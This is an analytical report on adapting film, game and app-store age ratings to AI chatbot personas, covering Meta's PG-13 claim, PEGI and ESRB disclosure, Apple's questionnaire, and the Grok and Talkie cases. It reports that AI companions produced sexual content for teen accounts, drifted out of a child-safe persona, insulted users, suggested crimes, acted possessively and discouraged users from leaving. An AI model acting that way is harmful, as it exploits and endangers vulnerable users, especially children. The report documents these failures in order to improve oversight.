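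However, the 2025 survey also had parents rate 16 invented films from short descriptions. On average, they put a single scene of gun violence in the PG-13 range, whether it took place off screen or with some blood. Perhaps the words "gun violence" make people think of something worse than one scene. If so, "what most parents think" depends a good deal on how somebody asks them.

In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four 90-second scenes of gun violence from real films, with the blood and suffering edited out. Even a fairly permissive parent would set the minimum age at 15 when the shooting seemed justified and at nearly 16 when it did not. Parents who went to the cinema very often were more lenient. These ages do not strictly contradict a PG-13 rating, which only cautions parents about children under 13, but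 the American system has no category between PG-13 and R for a film that parents consider suitable for a 15-year-old.

The films parents watch may also partly shape their opinions. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, 1,000 parents watched six short scenes of violence or sex. The minimum age they gave for violent films fell from 16.9 to 13.9 over the course of the scenes. The researchers suggest that raters may become desensitized too, though they did not test any. CARA's raters watch around three films a day, but the rules allow the chair to space out screenings of successive versions of a film to avoid "diminished sensitivity". If a panel follows public opinion and has been watching the same films as the public, it has no independent standard that would show its ratings had become more lenient.

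The British Board of Film Classification handles changing opinion more openly. Its professional examiners apply published guidelines, which the board revises every few years after consulting the public. Each revision is dated, and parents can look up what changed.

### Meta's use of "PG-13"

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by" the PG-13 film rating, though no panel had watched the content they would show. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*, the new restrictions covered replies from Meta's AI as well as posts and searches. Meta was therefore partly trying to give a chatbot an age rating.

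The Motion Picture Association objected the same day and sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 28 October. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the association told Meta to dissociate both the teen accounts and its "AI tools" from the ratings. The association called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading". It argued that parents assign a PG-13 rating by watching an entire film and weighing its content in context, whereas Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated tools. Its lawyer Naresh Kilaru argued that any dissatisfaction with Meta's automated classification would make the public doubt film ratings too, according to Finnegan's *How Instagram’s ‘PG-13’ Branding for Teens Unraveled* (2026).

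Meta replied that it had never claimed the association would assess Instagram. It said that parents already knew what PG-13 meant, and that it had used the comparison to help them understand what their teenagers would see. Meta also invoked nominative fair use, a doctrine in American trademark law that lets a company use another company's trademark to refer to that other company's product.

In December, Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association settled on 31 March 2026 after mediated talks. Meta agreed to reduce its references to PG-13 substantially from 15 April and to add a disclaimer, whose text appears in the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). In the disclaimer, Meta states that the association did not work on the settings, does not endorse them and does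 not rate content on Instagram. Meta also says that it drew "inspiration" from the public guidelines, but that "the experience may not be exactly the same" because its moderation systems are not a ratings board. The content policies did not change.

The association overstated its case in one respect. A company could apply the published PG-13 criteria without convening a panel of parents, much as British examiners apply guidelines without being a panel of parents. But Meta based the comparison on a review of its own policies, which describe what it intends its systems to do. The settlement did not resolve whether the replies teenagers actually get from Meta's AI resemble a PG-13 film. Some of the criteria are also unclear when applied to chats. A PG-13 film may normally use a strong sexual swear word only once, but a chat can go on for months, and nobody has decided whether the limit would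 apply to each reply, each conversation or each user.

### Which parts of the method work for personas

The film rules require every released copy to be identical to the one the raters saw. A persona has no fixed copy, because each user's messages, settings and memories shape its replies.

Volume is also a problem. Valenti argued that no single body could rate television because there was too much of it. At the time, CARA rated about 600 films a year, or 1,200 hours of viewing, while television put out about 2,200 hours a day, so a year of the panel's work would cover little more than half a day of television. Thompson answered that a joint board could set common standards and ensure they were applied consistently. A joint board would work better for chatbots than one central panel, but even a very large staff could not read conversations that have not happened yet.

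A panel rating personas would have to judge a sample of conversations, and a sample can miss things. Suppose that in 1% of conversations where users say goodbye, a companion urges them to stay. A panel that read 50 such conversations, chosen at random, would have about a 60% chance of never seeing this (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). With 300 conversations, the chance would be about 5%. Film raters can state that a film contains no nudity because they have watched all of it, but persona raters could only report how often they saw a behavior, in how many conversations and with what kinds of user.

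The voting procedure would need little change. Raters could read the same transcripts, vote before discussing them and record the passages behind their decisions. The standard would need more thought because parents are the right judges for a parental warning, but adult users would be better placed to say whether a companion behaved as its description had led them to expect. An appeals process for personas should also let users argue that a label is too mild.

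The rule on versions may be the most useful one to copy. A distributor who changes a rated film needs a new rating for the new version and, if the rating differs, must normally withhold that version until the original has been out of cinemas for 90 days. A persona's label would similarly be tied to a particular model and system prompt, and would lapse when the provider changed either. This would require providers to start disclosing which version of a model their chatbots use.

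Persona raters could also check whether their own standards drift. The organizers could include a few transcripts from earlier years in each new batch, without marking them as old, and compare the new ratings with the original ones. If the panel rated the same transcripts more and more leniently over time, its standards would have changed, even if the personas had not.

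## How game ratings rely on publishers' disclosures

What a video game shows, like what a persona says, depends partly on the user's actions, and many games take more than 50 hours to finish. Raters therefore ask the publisher what a game contains and check the answers against a video or a short period of play. Studies of the resulting labels found that they almost always disclosed violence but often omitted milder content, and that many popular mobile games lacked a notice that they sold random prizes. Since June 2026, the European system has also raised age ratings for features such as penalties for staying away, which some companion chatbots could share.

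### From questionnaire to rating

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry's trade association founded in 1994, rates games in North America. Its labels have three parts: an age category (such as Everyone, Teen or Mature), content descriptors, and "interactive elements", which are notices about features such as purchases or contact with other players.

The publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language and gambling, as well as context, rewards and how much control the player has. It also sends a video of typical play and the most extreme content, including relevant material in the game's files that players can't access. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend all three parts of the label, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The publisher can accept the result or change the game and resubmit it.

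The raters watch a video of the game instead of playing it. In ESRB's *A Conversation with Bill and Rocco*, staff say they want to see violent scenes along with the build-up to them, not a "decapitation montage". Other staff compare the video with the questionnaire, and the raters may read scripts and lyrics to judge the language, according to Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*. After release, testers may play the game to check whether the publisher disclosed everything.

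Most of Europe uses Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), which rates games 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. The publisher's answers automatically produce a provisional rating. Before PEGI licenses a boxed game to carry that rating, an outside body examines the game itself. The Dutch institute NICAM examines games provisionally rated 3 or 7, and Britain's Games Rating Authority examines the rest.

PEGI's code of conduct promises a review "in full", but this does not require examiners to play the whole game. In TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games*, the British authority's director general, Ian Rice, says examiners usually get about a day with a test version that has cheats for jumping around in the game. They also check what happens when a player fails, such as "when you shoot the hostage that you're not supposed to", because publishers' footage tends to show skilled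 play. Anyone examining a persona would have a similar reason to go beyond the provider's sample conversations, for instance by insulting the persona or trying to leave the conversation.

For games sold only online, both boards use a shared questionnaire that produces ratings immediately, and they check some games afterwards. PEGI used to issue about 1,500 licences a year and now issues about that many a day, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026), notes from a June briefing.

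### Penalties for omissions

The ESRB has fined publishers since 2000. It raised its maximum fine for non-disclosure to $1 million in 2006, the year in which hidden sexual content in a Grand Theft Auto game led to a federal order. PEGI sets its fines by the seriousness of the omission:

| Omission | First breach | Third breach |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or grossly negligent, hiding content that would have raised the age rating | €100,000 to €250,000 | €500,000 |
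| Negligent, with the same effect | €5,000 to €20,000 | €75,000 |
| Discovered before release | Up to €5,000 | €10,000, a ban from the system, or both |

PEGI can also order a publisher to relabel or recall a game, retrain the staff who fill in its questionnaires, or pay for extra screening of its future games.

Actual fines can be very small. PEGI fined Activision Blizzard and Plaion €5,000 each for failing to disclose loot boxes in *Diablo Immortal* and an edition of *Hunt: Showdown*, respectively, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Activision Blizzard, Plaion fined for not disclosing loot boxes*. A loot box is a purchase whose contents the buyer learns only after paying. PC Gamer covered the first fine under the headline *Activision Blizzard fined 0.00007% of one year's earnings*.

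Loot boxes did not affect a game's age rating at the time, so hiding them could hardly fall into the most serious category of breach. Now that PEGI rates games with loot boxes 16 or higher, a publisher that deliberately hides them in a game with a lower rating could face a fine of €100,000 or more for a first breach.

### Content that descriptors missed

Kimberly Thompson, whose study found rising violence in films with the same rating, also compared games with their labels. In *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Haninger and Thompson (2004) drew a random sample from all 396 Teen-rated games on the major American consoles by April 2001 and played 81 games for at least an hour each.

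| Content | Games in which the researchers saw it | Of those, games with a matching descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 12 | 1 |

The researchers found that 39 games (48%) contained something that could have warranted a descriptor but did not receive one. The true figure may be higher, since an hour covers only a small part of most games. But in seven games the ESRB had listed content that the researchers did not find, so the publishers' disclosures also included things that an hour of play missed.

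Thompson's team then studied a random quarter of the 147 Mature-rated games for the consoles of the time. Harvard (2006) reports that 81% of the sample had content not mentioned on the box. HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content* reports 45 examples across 29 games.

ESRB (2006) replied that its descriptors, like those for films, are not a complete list of contents. It objected that the researchers used their own definitions, and that labelling every fleeting instance would "litter" the packaging. It also pointed out that 97% of the violent games had a descriptor for violence.

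The board also cited surveys in which parents agreed with its ratings 82% of the time. In an earlier survey, 400 parents watched footage from 80 games and more than 75% agreed with the rating, according to GameSpot's *Study*. Neither result measures how well the label predicts a game's content, because a parent who has watched the footage can agree that a game suits teenagers without having expected what it showed.

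Thompson's team wanted raters to play games before rating them, but the ESRB called playing them all the way through "naïve and impractical". If three raters each spent 50 hours on each of 1,000 games a year, the work would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 people working full time. That would be expensive but possible. The board argued more convincingly that raters could finish a game and still miss content, and that anyone skilled enough to finish so many games would no longer judge them like an ordinary parent. The risk of missing content is even greater with a persona, because it has no ending to reach.

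### Missing loot-box notices

In April 2020, both boards announced a notice for games with loot boxes, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". Whether a game sells random items is usually a matter of fact, whereas raters can reasonably disagree about how much violence is too much. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, therefore checked the boards' use of the notice against each other.

PEGI and the ESRB disagreed on 40 (60.6%) of the 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labelled. Most of the disagreement arose because PEGI wrote to publishers twice a year inviting them to add the notice to older games, while the ESRB applied it only to new ratings. After removing games affected by this difference and a few special cases, Xiao found five real failures among 31 games (16.1%). Four were the ESRB's, though it accepted the blame for only one.

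In *Genshin Impact*, among the most popular games in the world, players pay for random draws, or loot boxes, to obtain new characters. Its developer, miHoYo, did not disclose the draws, and the ESRB left the game without a notice for more than two years. The board told Xiao that it had tested games after release but had "largely focused" on content that might affect the age rating or descriptors, which loot boxes did not.

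PEGI did label *Genshin Impact*, but it told Xiao that examiners can miss loot boxes because the shop may not show them in a test version, which is not connected to the game's servers. PEGI therefore has to rely heavily on what publishers disclose. Examiners of a persona could have a similar problem if the provider gave them a test version without the memory or notifications that users get.

The results were worse for mobile games. Xiao took 100 games from Google's Play Store that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. Only 29 displayed the notice. Xiao played the other 71 and found that they all still sold loot boxes. The 100 games had been among the highest-earning, so the share without the notice may differ for the rest of the store. The 71% is also not directly comparable with the 16.1%, because two boards can agree on a game and both be wrong.

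The International Age Rating Coalition, which runs the questionnaire that Google uses, replied that the notice had reached the Play Store only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier did not need it. Xiao answered that all of those older games had since received software updates, and that each update was a chance to ask the developer again. Xiao also quickly found 11 games without the notice that were released after that date, though the coalition said many of them had been submitted earlier.

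When Xiao sent the coalition a list of 84 unlabelled games, the coalition agreed to label 79, but it labelled each store entry separately. *Castle Clash* had 15 entries for different languages and regions, and at first only the English entry Xiao had reported received the notice. The same could easily happen with a popular companion chatbot that exists in many near-identical copies.

### Features that raise the age rating

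Until June 2026, a game could sell loot boxes and still get a PEGI 3 rating. PEGI then added four kinds of feature to its criteria for newly submitted games (PEGI, 2026).

| Feature | Lowest possible rating |
|---|---|
| Purchases: offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| Purchases: tradable crypto items that players need in order to play | 18 |
| Paid random items | 16, and 18 in some cases |
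| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests or login streaks | 7 |
| Loss of content or status already acquired, for players who do not return | 12 |
| Communication with no muting, blocking, reporting or moderation | 18 |

PEGI can rate a game 7 if spending is off by default, according to Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update*. Germany's separate rating board introduced similar rules about two years earlier, but only one game had used such a control to earn a lower rating, according to Better Internet for Kids. The prospect of a lower rating has evidently been a weak incentive.

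At the June briefing, PEGI explained why it treats rewards for returning to a game differently from penalties for staying away. It compared a daily reward to a cliffhanger at the end of a television episode, which can be part of the fun. Taking away something a player already has, it said, is "like a punishment" that younger children do not understand. Some of the criteria rest on thin evidence. Academics told PEGI that there was no hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI and its advisers still settled on a rating of 16.

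PEGI's general reason is that parents now worry more about time, money and strangers, and that parental controls help only those parents who set them up. PEGI said a higher rating was meant to inform parents and was "not a punishment" for companies. But the rating also has legal force in some places, such as Britain, where shops cannot sell a PEGI 16 game to anyone under 16, according to VGC's *All games with loot boxes in them*.

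PEGI's code leaves what players say to each other out of the age rating, because the publisher did not write it. Under the new rule on communication, PEGI instead rates the protections around that talk. Nobody can inspect a persona's replies beforehand either, but a rater could similarly check whether users can report a reply or turn off romantic behavior.

### Rechecking games already on sale

In October 2026, PEGI also began to raise the ratings of some games that were already on sale (Steininger, 2026, *Paid Random Items*). The recheck covers digital games with paid random items and a rating of 3, 7 or 12, according to a statement by a manager at the Games Rating Authority (Petryszyn, 2026, *Koniec z PEGI 3 dla gier z lootboxami. Europejski system zaostrza zasady*). Its aim is to keep ratings consistent over time (焦生肉, 2026, *「ガチャ」入りゲームは16歳以上対象に…！欧州PEGI、既存作品も順次更新*). *Pokémon Go* was among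 the games that moved to 16 (VGC, 2026, *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16*).

Some ratings remain inconsistent. *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the football game *EA Sports FC 27* is rated 16 while *FC 25* is still rated 3, although PEGI lists paid random items for both. PEGI reasons that a game on disc has a limited lifespan and that there is little point in rerating one whose successor is about to appear. A parent who sees both games in a second-hand shop could still conclude that the older one is a different kind of game.

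Another case suggests that the recheck relied partly on old records. *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe* (Theriault, 2026) lists *Mario Kart Tour* among the games now rated 16. The game has closed, and Xiao had excluded it from the Play Store sample because it no longer contained loot boxes by early 2023.

The recheck does not cover pressure to return. PEGI has no record of which older games penalize players for staying away, because it did not ask publishers about this in its questionnaires. A board that wanted to rerate personas under new criteria would have the same problem unless it had kept full transcripts of the conversations behind each rating.

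### The ESRB's objection

The ESRB has no plans to follow PEGI. It bases age ratings on content and context, and lists features such as spending and online contact separately. The board says its own research shows that parents want to know about such features but that "it could be confusing" if they influenced the age category, according to a statement quoted in Carcasole's *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*. A new football game with paid card packs may therefore be rated 16 in Europe and Everyone in the United States.

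The statement includes no figures on the confusion. The ESRB reports that, in a 2025 survey, most parents considered each of the three parts of its label very or extremely important. This supports keeping the notices but does not show that combining them with the age rating would confuse anyone.

According to GamesMarket's *ESRB Reportedly Will Not (Yet) Include Criteria Unrelated to Content*, Rice acknowledged that rating boards had long shared the ESRB's view, but expected most of them to move toward PEGI's because parents' concerns have changed. PEGI's director general, Dirk Bosmans, pointed to the German example and to developments in European regulation. The two boards may therefore disagree partly because they face different political pressures.

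The ESRB is right that a single number loses information. A rating of 16 could be for realistic violence or for packs of football cards, so a parent who reads only the number may guess the wrong reason. But a parent who reads only the ESRB's category will not learn about the card packs at all. Under either system, parents can learn about the packs by reading the whole label.

*Genshin Impact* points to a practical advantage of PEGI's approach. The ESRB missed the game's loot boxes partly because its testers focused on features that could change the age rating or descriptors. Examiners are likely to pay more attention to a feature that can raise the rating, and publishers have more to lose by hiding it. The ESRB could gain much of this benefit by checking its notices as carefully as its age ratings.

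### A companion that sulks

An invented companion called Juno shows the difference between the two approaches. Juno talks only about harmless subjects, so its content alone would earn a PEGI 3 and an ESRB Everyone. The table gives examples of how Juno's label might change with each feature. These labels are only illustrations based on criteria for games, and neither board has issued any like them.

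| Juno's behavior | PEGI's approach | The ESRB's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a bonus for each day in a row that the user visits | 7 | Everyone, no notice |
| Lowers the user's "friendship level" after a missed day | 12 | Everyone, no notice |
| Sulks when the user says goodbye, with no other effect | 3 or perhaps 7 | Everyone, no notice |
| Sells surprise gifts | 16 | Everyone, with "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" |

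The rule behind PEGI's 12 rating does not clearly apply to the third row, because users who make Juno sulk lose no content or status. Yet PEGI's reason for the rule, that young children do not understand this kind of punishment, applies to a sulking friend at least as well as to a lost reward. Some games already do something similar. According to Kotaku, *Animal Crossing* and *Clash of Clans* both chastise players to some degree for long breaks.

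The ESRB could cover Juno without changing its principle by adding a notice such as "Discourages Leaving". Adults choosing a companion would find this more useful than a 12 rating, which only means that Juno is unsuitable for young children. For parents, an age rating has the advantage that shops and parental controls can enforce it. A label could include both, with the notice giving the reason for the age rating.

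Either approach would be easier to apply to the bonus than to the sulking. Juno's provider has to program a daily bonus, so it can answer yes or no when asked whether there is one. The sulking might come from the model without anyone having asked for it, and might appear only in some conversations. The provider could honestly answer "no" on a questionnaire and be wrong, and a penalty for concealment would not prevent that mistake. Measuring how often Juno sulked would require a large sample of goodbyes, like the one a panel of persona raters would need.

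## How app stores rate apps from developers' answers

Developers of chatbot apps already fill out a questionnaire of this kind. Before an app appears in Apple's App Store or on Google Play, its developer answers questions about what it contains, and software computes an age rating from the answers. This self-declared rating works tolerably well for a calculator or a racing game, whose developer knows what is in it, but much less well for an app with several very different personas, such as xAI's chatbot Grok.

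### Apple's questions and the ages they produce

Apple asks developers about seven subjects: in-app controls, capabilities such as messaging, mature themes, medical topics, sex and nudity, violence, and activities based on chance. Developers state whether their app has each feature. For most kinds of content, they also choose between "infrequent" and "frequent", and the age rating depends heavily on that choice, as Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* sets out.

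| Content | If infrequent | If frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity or crude humor | 9+ | 13+ |
| Mature or suggestive themes, such as sexual innuendo | 9+ | 16+ |
| Medical or treatment information | 13+ | 16+ |
| Non-explicit sexual content, including erotic dialogue | 13+ | 18+ |
| Realistic violence | 13+ | 18+ |
| Explicit sexual content | Not allowed in the store | Not allowed in the store |

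An app in effect gets the highest age rating that any single answer produces. A chatbot that swears frequently (13+) and makes occasional innuendos (9+) would get 13+, and a parent who saw only the age could not tell which answer led to it.

Apple defines each kind of content with examples but doesn't say how often counts as "infrequent" or "frequent". For suggestive themes, answering "frequent" instead of "infrequent" raises an app's rating from 9+ to 16+. A game developer can at least count the scenes, but it is unclear what a chatbot developer should count. Meta's use of "PG-13" for chatbots raises the same problem.

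The same answer can also produce different age ratings in different countries. An app whose only notable feature is loot boxes gets 9+ under Apple's general table, "All" in South Korea, 12+ in Vietnam, 16+ in Australia and 18 in Brazil. Apple applies local rules, so the spread reflects disagreement among governments about one well-defined feature.

Apple does not ask whether an app rewards daily visits, punishes absence or discourages people from leaving, though these behaviors matter in a companion. Juno, the invented companion that sulks at goodbyes, could therefore be rated 4+. If Juno also sold surprise gifts, its rating would rise to 9+ under Apple's system but would be 16 under PEGI's criteria for games.

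Apple's current age ratings date from 2025, when it replaced 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+ and kept 4+ and 9+, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*. Apple automatically assigned new ratings to existing apps based on their developers' earlier answers. Developers then had until 31 January 2026 to complete a longer questionnaire, after which Apple would not accept updates from those who had not completed it. Developers may raise the rating that Apple calculates but may not lower it, according to AppleInsider's *App Store developers must now provide more age rating details*.

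Apple also told developers to include "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when judging how often sensitive content appears, according to an email quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac. Without this instruction, a developer might describe only the text and pictures it made itself. But the instruction does not help a developer who doesn't know how often the chatbot produces such content.

### Who checks the answers

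Apple's staff review apps before they go on sale. According to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, they kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in 2025, and the company closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Neither figure covers age ratings, so the share of wrong ratings that reviewers catch remains unknown.

In 2026 Apple also clarified its ban on developers who misrepresent an app during review and change it after approval, for example by adding features that reviewers never saw. A provider that hid an erotic companion until after the review would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a companion that reviewers saw but that became more explicit when the provider changed the underlying model. The provider can make such a change on its own servers without sending Apple an update, so refusing updates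 is also a fairly weak penalty for a chatbot provider that leaves the questionnaire unanswered.

Google Play uses the International Age Rating Coalition's questionnaire, which game publishers also use for digital releases. One set of answers produces ratings for several regions, so an American sees an ESRB category such as Teen and a European sees a PEGI number. Google says developers and the coalition are responsible for the ratings. It also warns that a rating describes how mature an app's content is, not whether the developer designed the app for a certain age group.

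A developer's wrong answer matters more in some countries than in others. In the European Economic Area, Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google blocks users it has identified as minors from getting apps rated 18+ and filters those apps out of their searches. It does not apply this block in the United States.

Xiao's check of loot-box notices on the Play Store showed that the coalition's system can miss a feature even when outsiders can find it by playing. Developers' answers are likely to be even less reliable for a persona that turns romantic only with some users.

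### Grok's ratings

In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok's iPhone app. One was Ani, an anime-style young woman whose system prompt described her as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" with "an extremely jealous personality". The journalist Casey Newton found that she would describe virtual sex, including bondage. Another companion, a red panda, had a "bad" mode in which it insulted users and then suggested committing crimes together.

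9to5Mac reported in *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* that the App Store then listed Grok as suitable from age 12. The listing had content descriptors for suggestive themes, medical information, and profanity, each rated infrequent or mild.

These descriptors roughly explain Grok's 12+ rating. In the table Apple used before its 2025 change, mild suggestive themes and mild profanity each led to 9+, while mild medical information led to 12+. Grok apparently got its rating because it might give health advice, and Ani had no effect on it. Frequent sexual content would have meant 17+. Apple's guidelines also banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" at any age, so a full description of what Ani did might have kept her out of the store.

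A reviewer who exchanged only a few messages with Ani could easily have missed the problem and seen just a flirtatious cartoon character. Grok makes the relationship with a companion into a kind of game, and Ani became sexually explicit only after the user had spent some time with her.

By January 2026, Grok was rated 13+ on the App Store and Teen on Google Play. Its three old answers would produce a 13+ rating under Apple's new table, in which infrequent medical information leads to 13+. xAI may have answered the new questions by then, but if it did, it cannot have declared frequent sexual content, because that would have made the rating 18+.

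Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that app users who gave a teenage age got the default chat, voice modes for children's stories and trivia, and one companion, a red panda called "Good Rudi". Users who gave an adult age also got the companions Ani and "Bad Rudi", and modes with names such as "sexy", "unhinged" and "conspiracy". The app accepted whatever age the user entered, and the website did not ask for one.

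That division did not hold. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content, even with the app's "Kids Mode" on. If the division had held, 13+ might have been a defensible rating for what a 13-year-old who gave their true age would see. Most experiments on persona drift used research setups, but a company had put this persona on sale for teenagers. Common Sense Media does not say how many messages the change took or in what share of conversations it happened, so parents cannot tell from its assessment whether Good Rudi failed usually or only sometimes.

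The testers also found much that an adult could not learn from either store's age rating. Users unlocked clothing for companions by keeping "streaks" and raised their relationship level by doing things the companion liked. The app sent notifications inviting them back, sometimes to a sexual scene. Companions were possessive and compared themselves favorably with the user's real friends.

### Apple's rule for romantic companions

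On 2 November 2026, Apple announced a new item, "Dating and Relationships", for its questionnaire. It covers dating between real people and "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Apple says an app that includes either gets a minimum rating of 18+.

Developers have been able to make the declaration since 16 November. They must make it whenever they submit an update or change their questionnaire, and every app must have one by 12 January 2027. In Brazil, where the rating is also 18, developers who think their app should have a lower rating can apply to the Ministry of Justice. Apple mentions no similar option for other countries in its announcement.

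Under Apple's definitions, the companion may be a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion", and its exchanges may be "scripted or generated". Ani fits this description. If xAI still offers her in Grok's iPhone app in January, it will have to declare her, and the app will have to be rated 18+. The rule could also affect Character.AI and Replika, but Apple has not said what ratings they will get, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

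The new item is stricter than the old question about sexual content. It has no "infrequent" option, so a developer cannot lower the age rating by arguing that few users reach the romantic part. Under the old question, an app with occasional erotic dialogue could have got 13+. The new item also covers romance without sex, so an app with a chaste virtual boyfriend will now get 18+.

Its limits are harder to apply to general assistants. ChatGPT's Friendly preset is not a dating feature, but if it flirted back with a lonely user for weeks, it would arguably become a conversational companion that engages the user in romantic exchanges.

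The rule does not cover a companion that is only a friend, no matter how jealous it is or how hard it tries to stop people from leaving. Providers therefore have a reason to call their personas friends. The name should not matter, because the definition is about what the companion does, but Apple would have to talk to the persona to learn how it behaves.

### The removal of Talkie

Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, has about 11 million monthly users across its app and website. In late November 2026, ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that its characters had sent children sexually inappropriate and abusive messages. Apple removed the app from its store worldwide, according to *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

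AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) reports that Apple gave sexual content as its reason for removing Talkie, and dates the removal to Wednesday 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, cites a tracking service that recorded the app's disappearance on 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores where it was sold. By Faisal's account, Apple acted after the reporters had presented their findings to the company but before they published them.

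Reuters reported that Talkie was rated 18+ in both stores, which seems the right rating. But Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found that the American listing on Google Play still had a Teen rating on 28 November. Both reports could be correct if the rating differed between countries, as the coalition's system allows.

MiniMax's own age limits for Talkie were lower than 18. The guide *Talkie*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the app's stated minimum age as 16. Reuters found that the app turned away users under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, based on the age they entered. A parent looking into Talkie could have found 18, 16, 14 and "Teen" all given as the right age.

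On the App Store, at least, labelling does not seem to have been the problem. Apple had given Talkie its highest age rating, and children used it anyway. Even an accurate rating may not keep children out if nobody checks the user's age. Apple could not raise the rating further, and it does not allow explicit sexual content at any rating, so its remaining option was to remove the app. Removal had limited reach. According to Faisal, copies already on people's phones kept working, and Talkie remained available on Google Play and the web.

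The 18+ rating was of little use to adults either. The investigation also found company documents showing that MiniMax had designed the app to deepen users' emotional bonds with its characters. An adult deciding whether to start a relationship with a character would probably want to know this, but could not have learned it from the rating, which also applies to gambling apps and apps with frequent references to alcohol.

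### One rating for many personas

Both stores rate the whole app rather than the individual personas users talk to. Grok's 13+ rating covered both Ani and a trivia game for children. Character.AI has millions of characters, and in May 2026 its Google Play page, *Character AI*, showed a single rating of Teen for all of them, with the descriptor "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". The descriptor is true, but it gives users almost no help in predicting how any particular character will behave.

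Questions about frequency make the problem worse, because a rare persona can disappear in the average. If persona *i* accounts for a share *q*ᵢ of an app's conversations, and a proportion *p*ᵢ of those conversations contain sexual content, then the rate for the whole app is

P = Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Suppose one companion accounts for 2% of an app's conversations, and 90% of those turn sexual, compared with 0.1% of conversations with the other personas. The rate for the whole app is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.9%. A developer could honestly call that infrequent and get a 13+ rating from Apple, even though a user who picked the companion would encounter sexual content in nine out of ten conversations.

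Apple's new rule avoids this error because a single romantic companion makes an app 18+, however small its share of the conversations. But the rule rates everything else in the app too strictly. If a parent's settings block 18+ apps, a teenager also loses the app's homework helper. A provider could solve this by moving its romantic companions into a separate app, which would make both apps' ratings more informative. But it might keep them in the main app because they attract users to it.

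Apple already requires developers to provide a way to restrict user-created content by age when it exceeds the app's declared rating, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*. To comply, a service like Character.AI would need a rating for each character, not just for the app, so that it could identify the characters that exceed the app's rating.

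Rating each persona separately would be a clear improvement for Grok, where the difference between Ani and a trivia game is obvious. It would not have been enough for Good Rudi, a red panda who tells stories. A rater who spent half an hour with him might well have found him harmless and given him a low age rating. The sexual content came later, in the voices of other companions, so the rater would have had to talk for much longer and know what else was in the app.

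## Whether parents and users understand ratings

Even a correct rating for Good Rudi would have helped parents only if they saw and understood it. Surveys of parents tend to mix together whether they notice a rating, say they use it, know what it means, agree with it, and can predict from it what a product contains. The answers to these questions can be very different for the same rating.

*Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* (1998) covers more of these questions than any other survey, but it is old. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a nonprofit, commissioned the survey, in which interviewers telephoned 1,358 parents of children aged 2 to 17 and 446 children aged 10 to 17. American television had introduced its ratings only the year before. The ratings combined six age categories, from TV-Y (all children) to TV-MA (mature audiences), with five letters for kinds of content, such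 as V for violence.

### Noticing and using a rating

In 1998, 82% of parents had seen or heard something about the television ratings. A particular show's rating was harder to notice because it appeared on screen for only about 15 seconds at the start. Of the parents who used the ratings for their children, 67% had wanted to see a rating and missed it, and 29% had done so more than ten times. In the same group, 84% wanted the rating to reappear during the show. The problem could be worse for a companion chatbot, because users may see its description once and then talk to it for months.

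In the survey, 54% of parents said they often or sometimes used the ratings to decide what their children watched, but only 32% of the children said their parents used them. Part of the gap arises because the children surveyed were all at least 10, and parents of younger children used the ratings more. But the figures imply that about 47% of parents with no child under 10 used them, so either some parents exaggerated or some children didn't notice.

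Parents' survey answers about using ratings can differ greatly from their behavior. In 1998, 65% of parents said they would use a V-chip, a device in television sets that blocks shows by their rating, if they had one. Three years later, the Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) found that 53% of parents who owned a V-chip did not know they had it. Of those who did know, 36% had programmed it, so 17% of all owners were using it.

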